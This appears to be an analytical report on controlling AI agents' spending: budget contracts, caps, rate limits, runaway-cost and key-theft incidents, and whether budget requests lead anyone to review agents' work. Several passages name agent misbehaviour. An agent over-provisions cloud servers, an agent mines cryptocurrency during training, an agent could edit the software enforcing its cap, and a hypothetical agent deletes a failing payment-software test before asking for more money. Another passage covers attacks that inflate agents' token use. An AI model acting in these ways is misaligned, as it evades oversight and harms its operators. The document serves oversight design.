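- Ψ is the set of conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as an exhausted budget or a cancellation from outside.

A contract covers permissions as well as spending. In one of Ye and Tan's examples, an agent with a contract for data analysis may not use payment software even if it technically could. Every contract ends in one of four recorded states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. A reviewer could therefore tell an agent that finished its task from one that ran out of money, even if both had spent the same amount.

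An agent can issue contracts to subagents, but the resources it gives them must not total more than its own. Ye and Tan write this as Σ Rᵢ ≤ R_parent and call it a conservation law. An agent with 100,000 tokens could give 40,000 to each of two subagents, but not 60,000. The same rule applies to subagents that delegate further, so an agent cannot increase its budget by starting more subagents. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent as a reserve and returning a finished subagent's unused resources to a common pool.

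The law limits how much budget an agent can hand out, but the software still has to enforce each subagent's share. Ye and Tan had teams of three agents research, analyse and report on 50 topics, and found no violations of the law. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000, or 40 per cent too many, before the software halted it. Ye and Tan present this trial as evidence that enforcement works, but they acknowledge that the software, which adds up usage after each action, cannot interrupt a single request that uses many tokens.

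The largest reduction in token use came in a test on 70 coding problems. One agent wrote a program, and a second agent tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. With a contract, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens per problem, 90 per cent fewer than the 34,606 they used without one. They solved 37 problems (52.9 per cent) with the contract and 42 (60.0 per cent) without it (p = 0.13). The difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out that the contract made the agents less successful.

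The test cannot show how much of the saving came from the token budget, because pairs with a contract could also make at most three attempts, while the others could make six. Only the pairs with a contract received prompts that told them how much of their budget they had used.

The budget was 50,000 tokens, more than 14 times what those pairs used on average, and their usage varied so little that few runs can have come near it. The hard cap may therefore have stopped almost no runs. Tokens per attempt also fell by about 80 per cent. The prompts may explain that, but the lower limit on attempts could account for part of the drop, because later attempts use more tokens as the program resends a longer conversation.

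### Where a cap can sit

A company can set a cap in the program that runs the agent, at a gateway, with the model provider, or on its cloud account.

The agent program has the most detailed information about a run. It can track the task, the tools the agent has called and the subagents it has started, so it can cap spending on a single run and reserve money before each request. Many programs have cruder controls. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used agent frameworks and found that all of them could limit iterations and running time, but none had a built-in budget for cost.

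A cap in the agent program also covers only the requests that pass through that program. Docker's budgets, for instance, do not control work that its agents hand to an outside program. If an agent can edit the software that enforces its cap, the cap depends on the agent leaving that software alone. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, therefore advises companies to put cost controls outside the agent's control loop.

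A gateway can apply the same rules to agents that run on different programs and use different providers. In Amazon's version, administrators can set limits for each caller, model or tool, as AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* explains. They can also cut off one caller by setting its rate to zero, which takes effect within 30 seconds, according to AWS's *Rate limit metrics*. Setting the rate to zero works much more like a stop button than a monthly cap does. However, it can single out one agent only if each agent has its own identity, and it can't stop an agent that uses another key to contact the provider directly.

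The provider handles every request on the company's account, so an agent cannot avoid the provider's cap by changing its own software. Khan describes such caps as stronger but coarser than those in agent programs. They usually cover a whole organisation, project or key, and they do not count what the company spends with other providers.

Providers' caps can also have gaps. Anthropic warns in *Rate limits* that a spend limit on a customer's default workspace, a subdivision of its account, may miss some usage there, including agent sessions that Anthropic hosts and some use of Claude Code. The organisation-wide limit does count this usage. Anthropic's session budgets are unusually precise for a provider's cap because Anthropic runs the agent's loop as well as the model, so it can cap a single run from outside the agent's reach.

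A cap on a cloud account can cover services other than AI models. Google's covers one service in one project for a calendar month. When it takes effect, it pauses that service for everyone in the project, so one runaway agent can interrupt unrelated work. An administrator can lift the cap, but it then stays off for the rest of the month unless someone also raises the amount. An administrator who lifts it in a hurry to get colleagues working again could leave the runaway agent with no cap for weeks.

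Several of these companies also offer budgets that only send alerts, which are easy to confuse with caps that block requests. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, administrators who want requests to fail at the monthly limit must turn on a separate switch, "Enforce a hard limit". Amazon's budget alerts do not stop spending unless the customer adds an enforcement step, according to AWS's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs*. Mistral rejects requests once a workspace reaches its cap, according to its *Usage limits*.

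| Control | What happens at the limit | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, monthly cap for the customer's usage tier | Anthropic refuses requests | Next month, or with a higher limit |
| Anthropic, limit set by the customer | Anthropic refuses requests | On the date in the error message, or when the customer raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic, session budget | The session pauses | When the customer raises or removes the budget |
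| OpenAI, spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification | Work never stops |
| OpenAI, hard spend limit | OpenAI refuses requests | Next month, or when the customer raises or removes the limit |
| Google Cloud, alerts-only budget | Google sends alerts | Work never stops |
| Google Cloud, spend cap | Google pauses one service in one project | Next month, or when an administrator lifts the cap |
| AWS, budget alert | Amazon sends an alert | Work never stops |
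| Mistral, workspace limit | Mistral rejects requests | Next billing period, or when the customer raises the limit |

A provider can also change what a control does. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted an OpenAI settings page on which the company promised to reject requests once a project exceeded its monthly budget. OpenAI later turned these budgets into soft thresholds that only triggered alerts and let requests continue, according to the new wording a user quoted on its forum in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*. OpenAI has since brought back hard limits. A company that relied on the 2024 behaviour without rechecking it might not have noticed that its cap had stopped working.

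Hard caps also trigger messages, but these contain little information about the agent's work. When a cap takes effect, Google emails administrators and project owners instructions for lifting it. Anthropic can send an automatic message that names the paused session. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could receive this message and decide whether to raise the cap, in which case no person has to be involved.

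### Rate limits

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with the token-bucket algorithm, an older method for controlling network traffic. The bucket holds up to K units, which may be requests or tokens of text, and refills at r units a second. Each request takes some units out, and the system refuses a request if too few are left. Over t seconds, a user can use at most K + r·t units, which is a full bucket plus the refill. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a burst of ten can fail even if the user sends nothing else that minute.

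Providers count the text in different ways. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several companies, first deducts the input and the longest response the request allows, then corrects the figure as the model writes. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes this procedure, which resembles Khan's reservations but controls speed instead of total spending. Anthropic estimates the input when a request starts and counts the output as the model produces it.

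Anthropic's standard input limits do not count text read from the cache. At the 96.3 per cent cache hit rate of Smékal's agents, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute would allow about 54 million in total, so these limits restrain agents much less than they appear to.

When a rate limit blocks a request, the agent usually just waits. Anthropic's error message normally includes the number of seconds to wait, and its software for developers can retry automatically. An organisation that has reached its monthly cap gets the same error number, 429, but without a waiting time, and every retry fails until access resumes. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists separate codes for rate limits and for the spend limits of an organisation, a project or a key. A company's software may keep retrying for days after the budget has run out if it ignores these distinctions, while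 the agent merely appears slow.

Anthropic also has a "ramp limit", which blocks requests when a customer's use of a model rises far above its recent peak, even if that use is below the ordinary rate limit. An agent that suddenly starts hundreds of subagents could trigger it. But the limit rises as usage grows, and an agent that repeats the same failing step at a steady pace would never reach it.

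Rate limits bound how fast agents can spend, and therefore how far they can overshoot a cap when spending figures are delayed. Customers on the lowest of Anthropic's standard tiers can use 500,000 uncached input tokens and 100,000 output tokens of Fable 5.2 a minute, which costs $8 at list prices. Their monthly cap is $500, so their agents could use it up in just over an hour. On the highest standard tier, the limits allow $64 a minute and the monthly cap is $200,000. Agents that started spending at that rate on a Friday evening would reach the cap late on Sunday, before most of the staff were back at work.

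## How have runaway agents been noticed, and how late?

In the documented cases, people mostly learned of runaway AI spending from an invoice or a card charge, between a day and five months after it began. Several of the best-known cases involved thieves using a stolen key, or an ordinary job that somebody had set up badly, rather than a runaway agent. Two of the most repeated stories each go back to a single account that cannot be confirmed.

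### What bug reports show

Khan catalogued 63 confirmed incidents of overspending by agents between 2023 and April 2026, drawn from 21 open-source projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Khan looked for popular agent projects that had either a budget setting or a bug report about overspending, then searched their bug reports for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidates: the 63 incidents, 28 admissions by a project's maintainers that a cost control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and five borderline cases.

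Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails, are the main cause in 27 of the 110 entries. In 22, the main problem was that users could not see their costs properly. Another 11 came from agents handing work to subagents.

Two people independently sorted the entries by cause, and they often disagreed. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Other raters might therefore count noticeably more or fewer than 27 retry loops. The count of 22 entries about invisible costs is more reliable, because kappa for that cause alone was 0.78.

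Most of the losses were small. The largest, reported by one user, was about $2,150. Another user lost $235 in four days to a bug in Claude Code that made the agent repeatedly compress its own conversation. At least ten other reports from August to December 2025 describe the same pattern. In a different project, a second model that observed the agent's work added to the cost by using up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

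The catalogue shows that overspending recurs in separately developed projects, but not how often. Khan chose some of the projects because they had reports of overspending, and nobody knows how many other runs went well. Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found relevant reports in 12, though only one person classified those reports. The catalogue doesn't cover closed-source products or problems that companies recorded only internally.

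When developers fixed a problem, they often did so within a day or two of the report. The expensive delay came before anyone had noticed the problem. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. But the catalogue is built from bug reports, which people file when something has gone wrong, so a cap that stopped a loop at $5 would probably never appear in it.

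### Bills that came before any warning

A reader of The Register, a technology news site, ran up $30,141.33 in charges in April 2026 by using Claude Opus through Amazon Bedrock. According to Speed (2026), in *Bedrock and a hard place*, the reader had set up Amazon's Cost Anomaly Detection more than a month before first using Bedrock. It was set to send an alert if spending was at least $100 and 40 per cent above normal. The reader chose the option that was supposed to track all AWS services, but Amazon billed for Claude through its Marketplace, which sells other companies' products, and the alerts did not cover Marketplace charges.

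Promotional credits paid for the first $8,026.54, and Amazon sent no notice when they ran out. The reader found out from the invoice. Speed does not say what Claude was doing meanwhile, so the case is good evidence of a failed alert but not of a runaway agent.

Amazon told The Register that a different product, AWS Budgets, did cover these charges. On 19 August, AWS (2026) extended Cost Anomaly Detection to Claude and other outside models on Bedrock, with no set-up required. The alerts now break down a cost increase by service, account, region and type of usage. This could help an administrator find the source, but it would not show what an agent had been doing.

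Amazon has also overspent on Claude. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that one Amazon team used the model to match author records with products in the company's shop. The job cost $1.8 million, 860 per cent over budget, and failed. Nobody noticed the overspending for five months. The figures imply a budget of about $188,000. If the job ran for those five months and spent at an even rate, it would have used up its budget in the third week, and a hard cap would have saved about $1.6 million.

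Two other Amazon projects overspent by about $541,000 and $134,000. Amazon said a few isolated examples do not reflect how its teams work, but its engineers are now building automatic limits on what a project can spend. The Next Web suggests that such mistakes last so long because a badly configured AI job can keep running and adding to the bill, whereas a faulty program often crashes.

An autonomous agent was clearly responsible in the case of DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. On 9 May 2026, the agent asked DN42's volunteers to register it so that it could index the network, and mentioned that its key for Amazon's cloud would expire the following week. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of what followed.

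InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an agent that decided it needed five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then deployed the same template repeatedly, duplicating everything. Participants estimated that a rented server costing $5 a month could have done the job. The operator noticed about a day later, when charges appeared on a payment card, and shut the agent down. The bill was $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. The operator concluded that a better agent was needed next time.

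DN42's volunteers had been discussing the agent in their chat channel since the day it appeared, and some worried that it would scan their machines. They could refuse its requests, but they could not switch it off or see what it was spending, and some later teased it. The operator could have stopped it at any time but apparently was not watching.

The evidence for this case is limited, even though the reported sums are exact. Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that all of the evidence comes from Lan Tian's post and the operator's own statements. The operator asked for donations after announcing the bill, and it is unclear whether they had set up any spending alerts. Kelly also notes that the agent spent the money on cloud servers, which a limit on model calls would not have counted.

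Smaller unexpected bills are probably more common and rarely reach the news. Jenkins, a chief executive who builds agents, told Fortune (2026) that one of them had spent about $1,000 in a weekend.

### Two stories that cannot be confirmed

In one widely repeated story, two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, in a system that ran up a $47,000 bill. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups covered in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the engineer who published it as Teja Kusireddy. The company was GetOnStack, according to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* tells the story in the first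 person.

The weekly costs in the story do not add up to the $47,000 total. Anhaia gives them as $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658. If ZenML is right that the bill reached $47,000 within four weeks, a fifth week cannot explain the missing $21,342.

The retellings also differ on how the team found out. Anhaia says the team learned of the problem from the monthly invoice, while RapidFlow Automation says the team finally checked a dashboard. If a dashboard did show the cost, the team could have caught the loop much sooner.

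GetOnStack later developed a platform for running this kind of system, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem. The loss may well be real, but it cannot be confirmed because all these versions come from the same first-person account.

The loop itself is plausible, and Anhaia's suggestions for catching it are sensible. One agent kept sending nearly the same request to clarify the same section, so a program that compared each request with earlier ones could have raised an alarm on the second round. Anhaia also suggests a cap of $50 per conversation, which the agents would have reached in under two hours at the third week's rate of spending.

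In the other story, a company supposedly spent $500 million on Claude in one month. NoCode.tech's *A Company Just Accidentally Spent $500 Million on Claude in One Month* attributes it to an AI consultant, who told the news site Axios that a large client had forgotten to set usage limits on its employees' licences. This story cannot be confirmed either, because it is one person's remark and the client's name is not public.

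The sum is hard to believe, though not impossible. It is more than Salesforce expected to spend on Anthropic's models in all of 2026, and reaching it would take almost 18,000 people each spending as much as Microsoft's heaviest reported user. But one estimate of what Meta's tokens would cost for a month at list prices was even higher. Even if the story is true, it is about a whole workforce without limits and contains no evidence that any agent was out of control.

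### When outsiders spend the money

Thieves can run up a bill faster than a badly designed agent, because they want to use as much as they can before anyone stops them. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys. The agency's chatbot used Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, but the stolen keys gave access to every model on Amazon Bedrock. KPMG reports that another three-person team, in Mexico, usually paid $180 a month before thieves stole its Google Cloud key and spent more than $82,000 in 48 hours.

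METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, took much longer to notice a theft. In March 2026, an attacker obtained one of its keys through an insecure server that a researcher had set up to run agents. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $28,600 a day (METR, 2026).

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its evaluations normally use huge numbers of tokens and produce many odd errors, including spurious rate-limit messages, so staff had learned to ignore such errors. Its dashboard did not show everyone which requests had hit a rate limit. And because the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, METR had no growing bill and no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

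Staff eventually realised the increase in usage did not come from any evaluation. They traced it to the researcher's server, shut the server down and replaced the stolen key. METR believes the attacker did not reach any sensitive information. It has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible, reduced the number of meaningless alerts and begun to monitor keys for unusual use.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, treats a missing usage limit as a security flaw. Its list of the ten main risks for applications that use language models includes "unbounded consumption", which covers excessive use that runs up the operator's bill or makes a service unavailable, as well as large-scale querying to copy a model.

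Outsiders can also make an agent waste its owner's tokens without stealing anything, by tampering with the material it reads. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent may still finish its task, so its owner has no obvious reason to check the cost.

Chen and colleagues propose a defence in which a trusted program, the host, controls the budget from outside the agent:

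1. The host divides the job into fixed subtasks. It counts a subtask as finished only after checking the company's own records, for example to see whether an order has really changed. The agent's word is not enough.
2. The host gives each subtask one allowance of tokens. The agent cannot get another by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask.
3. A gateway reserves tokens before every request. It interrupts the subtask if the allowance runs out, or if the agent keeps repeating itself without making progress.
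4. An interrupted subtask can continue only with tokens from a separate recovery pool, which never refills.

Each allowance is B = (1 + ε) · max(Y, q), where Y is the number of tokens similar work needed in normal runs, q is the most tokens the first request could use, and ε is a safety margin. The host fixes Y in advance, so an attacker who makes one run longer does not raise that run's allowance.

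Chen and colleagues tested the defence on simulated customer-service tasks for businesses such as an airline, a shop and a phone company. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, agents completed 76 per cent of their tasks with or without the defence, and used almost the same number of tokens. Under the attack that used the most tokens, an undefended agent averaged 912,800 tokens per task, and the defence cut this by 77 per cent. Against the heaviest versions of two other attacks, it cut token use by 23 and 5 per cent. In the case with the 23 per cent saving, it also reduced the share of completed tasks from 57 to 43 per cent.

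Across the three attacks, agents completed 55 to 64 per cent of their tasks with the recovery pool but only 21 to 31 per cent without it. A budget that simply stops the agent therefore lets an attacker cause unfinished work instead of a large bill, which may be worse for a company whose customers are waiting. The defence also depends on knowing the steps of a job beforehand and being able to check each one in a database, so it suits airline refunds much better than open-ended research.

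### What notices first?

The better-documented cases differ more in how long the spending lasted than in how quickly the money went:

| Case | Cost | Average per day | First sign | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock user | $30,141 | about $1,000 | Invoice | Weeks |
| Amazon's matching job | $1.8 million | about $12,000 | Unknown | Five months |
| DN42 agent | $6,531 | about $6,500 | Card charges | About a day |
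| Three-person agency, stolen keys | $14,000 | $14,000 | Bank card charge | About a day |
| METR, stolen key | about $600,000 in free credits | about $28,600 | Usage that matched no evaluation | About three weeks |

An invoice is the slowest of these signals, and METR would never have received one. Alerts based on billing data are faster, but an agent can still spend a lot before one arrives. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and promises to refresh the underlying billing data at least once a day. It warns that costs can pass a threshold before the notification arrives. At their average rates, the DN42 agent would have spent about $3,300 in 12 hours, and the thieves in the Mexican case about $20,500.

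These delays matter much less when overspending lasts for weeks. An alert that arrived a day late would still have saved METR about 95 per cent of its stolen credits, and saved Amazon's team more than 99 per cent of what its job wasted after going over budget. In these longer cases, the main problem was that nobody received an alert or looked at the figures.

A company can also set alerts for actions instead of costs. InfoQ notes that Amazon's activity log records the launch of a server within minutes, although the cost may not appear in billing data until a day later. An alert about the first 48-processor server would have given the DN42 operator a chance to stop the agent before it made many duplicates. It would also have shown what the agent was doing, which a charge does not. Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's case, goes further and recommends blocking expensive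 types of server, so that the agent's request fails.

A hard cap works even if nobody is paying attention, which would have helped in most of these cases, but it needs accurate spending figures. In July 2026, a customer who normally spent less than $5 a month saw an estimated Amazon bill of $1.7 billion, according to nprateem in *AWS*, a post on the forum Hacker News. A commenter who had dealt with a similar mistake at Amazon said it can happen when the billing system applies a price meant for a gigabyte to every byte. An alert based on such an estimate would alarm the customer, but an automatic cap could shut down a company's working systems.

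People watching an agent can notice problems that never appear in a bill. DN42's volunteers were suspicious of the agent before its operator complained about the cost. But the people watching have to know what normal work looks like and be able to stop the agent. METR's staff had the expertise and the authority, and still took about three weeks to notice the problem, because heavy usage and strange errors were normal there.

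### Theft, bugs and misbehaviour

Unusual spending is most useful as a warning of theft. A thief usually wants as many tokens as possible, so theft raises spending, and at a company with small, steady bills almost any threshold would catch it. The agency's bill for one day was $14,000, roughly what it would normally spend in 80 to 115 years. But the model requested was a better clue than the amount. The agency's chatbot used only Haiku, so a request for any other model would have been suspicious however little it cost.

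Total spending is a late sign of a bug. An agent in a loop may repeat itself within seconds, but its spending has to build up before it exceeds normal variation, which was as much as 30-fold on a single task in Bai and colleagues' runs. An alert set at twice the average would therefore often go off during ordinary work, while one set at 30 times the average would let most loops waste a lot of money first. Repeated requests and a lack of progress are earlier signs and, unlike total spending, help distinguish a stuck agent from one working on a hard problem.

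None of the cases above involved an agent that deliberately did something its owner had forbidden and was caught because of its spending. The DN42 agent came closest, but by the operator's account it was doing its assigned task with terrible judgement. Misbehaviour can use few tokens, and even when it uses a lot of computing power, something else may reveal it first. For example, the developers of ROME, an experimental agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, found out through firewall alerts.

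## Does asking for more budget make someone review the agent's work?

A hard cap can stop an agent automatically, and a person has to decide only when someone asks to exceed it. In the procedures companies have described publicly, the approver learns which employee is asking, how much money they want, and sometimes what it is for. None of the descriptions mentions the approver looking at what the agent has done.

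### What the approver sees

HRKatha (2026) reports that Uber employees need special authorisation to exceed their monthly allowance for a coding tool. Huang and colleagues say Uber decides these requests case by case, which suggests that someone at least asks what the extra money is for.

Uber's engineers treat total spending as the product of six numbers: users, sessions per user, turns per session, requests per turn, tokens per request and price per token. If an employee's spending doubles because they ran twice as many sessions, they are probably doing more work, but if each session took twice as many turns, an agent may be struggling. Uber also has a dashboard that flags more than a dozen kinds of wasted spending in agent sessions. It built these tools to control costs, but they would also help an approver judge whether an agent's work was going well.

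Uber says that automated agents start a growing share of agent sessions, for example to review code, repair failed tests or sort through alerts, while people handle reviews and escalations. A procedure that relies on an employee asking for a larger budget may not cover an agent that no employee started.

An agent that passes a soft limit keeps running. One cybersecurity company in Huang and colleagues' survey sets a guideline of $800 a month for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff. When someone goes over it, their manager gets an alert and talks to them. A manager who knows the work can ask about the plan and open the agent's log, so this conversation could be a better review than a formal request. But it may come late. An agent that spends $20 an hour and passes the limit at 6 p.m. on Friday will have spent another $1,260 by 9 a.m. on Monday.

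Some budget approvals are decisions about the employee. At the travel-technology company in the same survey, an employee's $200 monthly allowance can rise to tens of thousands of dollars, depending on seniority and role. A senior engineer's larger allowance covers every agent that engineer runs, including ones nobody had thought of when the company granted it.

At the airline that budgets by project, the finance team decides on the agent's budget before work begins. The team is well placed to judge whether the project can afford an agent, but the agent has not yet done any work for the team to review.

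Apple plans to limit some teams to as little as $25 a day and make anyone who needs more ask senior leadership, according to Tilo. An agent spending $20 an hour would reach that limit in 75 minutes. Senior leaders have the authority to refuse, but they usually know less than a team leader about why a particular test keeps failing. If they received many requests, they would probably delegate the decision or permanently raise some people's allowances.

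### Accenture's project codes

Accenture gives much of the decision to the people who control project budgets. Since 1 October 2026, the consultancy has paid centrally for only $29 of Claude use per person each month, according to an internal announcement described in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude* (Cox, 2026). Employees have to charge anything above that to a Work Breakdown Structure, Accenture's budget code for a specific project or team, according to *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month* (Stan, 2026). Waterschoot notes that the extra spending also needs authorisation.

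In a statement to Forbes that Waterschoot quotes, Accenture said reports of "a firm limit" on employees' monthly use of AI tools were incorrect and described the $29 as an illustration of one part of how it pays for them. The announcement supports Accenture on the limit, since employees can keep using Claude if a project pays. But for an employee with no project to charge, the $29 may not be much different from a firm limit.

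A project leader knows what the work is for and what the client is paying. Waterschoot cites an estimate that more than 65 per cent of Accenture's bookings are fixed-price. On those projects, extra tokens reduce Accenture's margin, so the leader has reason to question a large bill but much less reason to question a small one, whatever the agent did. Some work also doesn't fit under one project code. One employee told colleagues they spent $500 to $1,000 a month on Claude Code to build a tool for several clients. If the employee divided that cost among the clients' projects, no project leader would see all of it.

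Employees soon looked for a way around the project charge. Cox saw internal messages from people who wanted to upgrade to Accenture's Premium plan so that their projects would not have to pay. That plan includes $250 of tokens a week, or about $1,080 a month, 37 times the $29. An upgrade replaces a project leader's repeated decisions with one decision about a licence. Accenture reviews licences periodically, but it looks at business priorities, job roles and patterns of use, none of which would show whether an agent had done something it shouldn't.

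In leaked audio from a June meeting, Justice Kwak, who leads Accenture's strategy for AI agents, said the firm's executives "are still asking the question of whether they're getting value" from AI spending. Charging the tokens to a project shows the bill to someone with more context, but that person still has to look at the work to learn whether it was any good.

### Results, boundaries and discussion

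Robert Simons's *Levers of Control* (1995) describes four kinds of system that managers use to control large companies. Managers use a beliefs system to communicate what the company values and a boundary system to set out what people must not do. With a diagnostic system, they compare results with a target and attend mainly to the exceptions. With an interactive system, they regularly involve themselves in their subordinates' decisions and question the assumptions behind the figures. A budget can be diagnostic in one company and interactive in another, depending on how managers use it.

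Most AI budgets are diagnostic, meaning that managers investigate when spending departs from the plan. That works when managers know roughly what a result should cost, but the cost of an agent's run varies greatly even on the same task. A manager who investigates every expensive run will therefore spend a lot of time on agents that did nothing wrong.

Simons uses "boundaries" to mean rules against kinds of conduct, such as accepting gifts from suppliers. An agent's boundaries in this sense are its permissions rather than a hard cap on its spending.

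The cybersecurity company's talks between managers and staff come closest to interactive control, but overspending triggers them, so a manager may never discuss an agent that stays within its budget. To use the budget interactively, managers would have to discuss agents' work regularly, including cheap runs. Simons recognised that this takes a lot of managers' time and expected companies to use few of their systems this way. A team with hundreds of agent runs a week could discuss only a sample.

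Simons was writing about people, who remember an awkward conversation with their manager. An agent usually starts its next run with no memory of such a conversation. Even if the employee found the discussion useful, the agent may repeat the same mistake unless somebody changes its instructions, tools or permissions.

Neely (2026), in *Govern AI value, not the token allowance (404 Media)*, makes a related criticism of Accenture's approach, arguing that a flat monthly ration "governs nothing except the invoice". Neely would measure what each dollar produces, such as proposals drafted or code shipped. That would be a better target than spending alone and would avoid penalising heavy users who do valuable work. But it is still a diagnostic measure, and an agent that got code shipped by deleting the tests it could not pass would score well on it.

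### Why refuse without looking?

A company can have a good reason to refuse a request for more money even if it has no idea how the work is going. In Rick Antle and Gary Eppen's model, from *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (1985), a manager knows more than the company's owner about how much money a project needs. The manager can ask for more than that and benefit from the excess, which economists call slack. The owner limits this by rationing capital, even though that means turning down some profitable projects.

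A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a task is worth $400 to the company and its cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $400. Only the manager knows the cost. The owner offers a fixed budget B. The manager accepts if B covers the cost, and keeps whatever is left over. The task goes ahead with probability B/400, and the company gains 400 − B if it does, so its average gain is (B/400)·(400 − B).

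| Budget offered | Share of tasks that go ahead | Company's average gain | Average slack | Average value lost on tasks that don't go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | $75 | $12.50 | $112.50 |
| $200 | 50% | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| $300 | 75% | $75 | $112.50 | $12.50 |
| $400 | 100% | $0 | $200 | $0 |

The owner does best by offering $200, although half of the tasks then go undone and all of those would have been worth doing. The owner does not review any work, and uses rationing as a substitute for the information they lack.

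Some of this carries over to AI agents. An employee who has worked with an agent for a week knows more about the task than the manager who gets the request. The employee may also benefit from slack, which lets them, for example, give the agent vague instructions and leave it to work out the details, or use the most expensive model for everything.

Other assumptions in the model also fail for AI agents. In the table, the company pays the whole budget whatever the task costs. With token billing, it pays only for what the agent uses, so a generous cap on a cheap task may cost nothing extra, which weakens the case for tight rationing. The manager in the model also knows the true cost, but the employee and the agent may both be unable to predict it. And a manager can hide how they spent the money, while an agent can leave a detailed record of its requests and tool calls. The company could read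 that record instead of rationing blindly, if someone there has the time.

The model also depends on the owner keeping to the limit. If a company caps each task at $50 but grants another $200 whenever anyone asks, the real budget is at least $250, and employees will soon learn this. Approving requests case by case therefore removes some of the pressure to ration. The company benefits in return only if the approver can tell a good request from a bad one and sometimes says no.

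### Approving actions instead of money

Coding agents can also ask for permission before individual actions, such as running a command. The user sees exactly what the agent is about to do, which is much more than a budget request usually shows. Even so, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are safe, so that figure does not prove carelessness. A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

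Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The tester stopped only six that the check missed, so if both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run for longer. Its figures from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

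People pay more attention to plans. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that they read plans and are willing to say no, but not that they would catch a dangerous one, since they may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. A budget request could therefore ask the manager to approve a plan for the remaining work instead of a sum.

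Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. Experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. They seem to watch for trouble and step in when they see it. For them, reaching a spending cap could be a useful occasion to check on an agent that has been running alone.

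Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. These include high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as deleting data or making a payment, and unusual behaviour such as an agent using a database outside its normal work. Users can set their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain amount. The framework also recommends keeping approval requests short and clear, training the people who approve them, and regularly checking that their oversight still works.

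Most of these checkpoints depend on what an agent is about to do, but a spending cap does not. An unexpected request for more money does count as unusual behaviour, at least if such requests are rare.

### An agent asks for $200 more

Suppose an agent has to update 40 parts of a company's payment software to work with a new version of a code library. It reaches its $50 cap after finishing eight parts and asks for $200 to do the other 32. The arithmetic looks fine, because the first eight cost $6.25 each and 32 more at that price would cost $200.

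Two different runs could produce this request. In one, the agent worked steadily and spent about $6.25 on each part. In the other, it finished the first seven parts for $2 each, then spent $36 on the eighth, retrying a test that kept failing and finally deleting it. The second agent probably needs only about $64 for the remaining parts, unless it gets stuck again. More importantly, it has removed a check from software that handles payments. A manager who sees only the sum, the purpose and the number of finished parts cannot tell these two runs apart.

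A useful request would contain:

- the original task, the person who assigned it, and any change in its scope since then;
- the work finished so far, with results from tests that the agent could not alter;
- the cost of each part, with repeated steps clearly marked;
- a list of what the agent changed, deleted or sent, and any action that the company's software blocked;
- a plan for the remaining work, an estimate of its cost, and any new permissions it needs;
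- the state of the software if the manager refuses.

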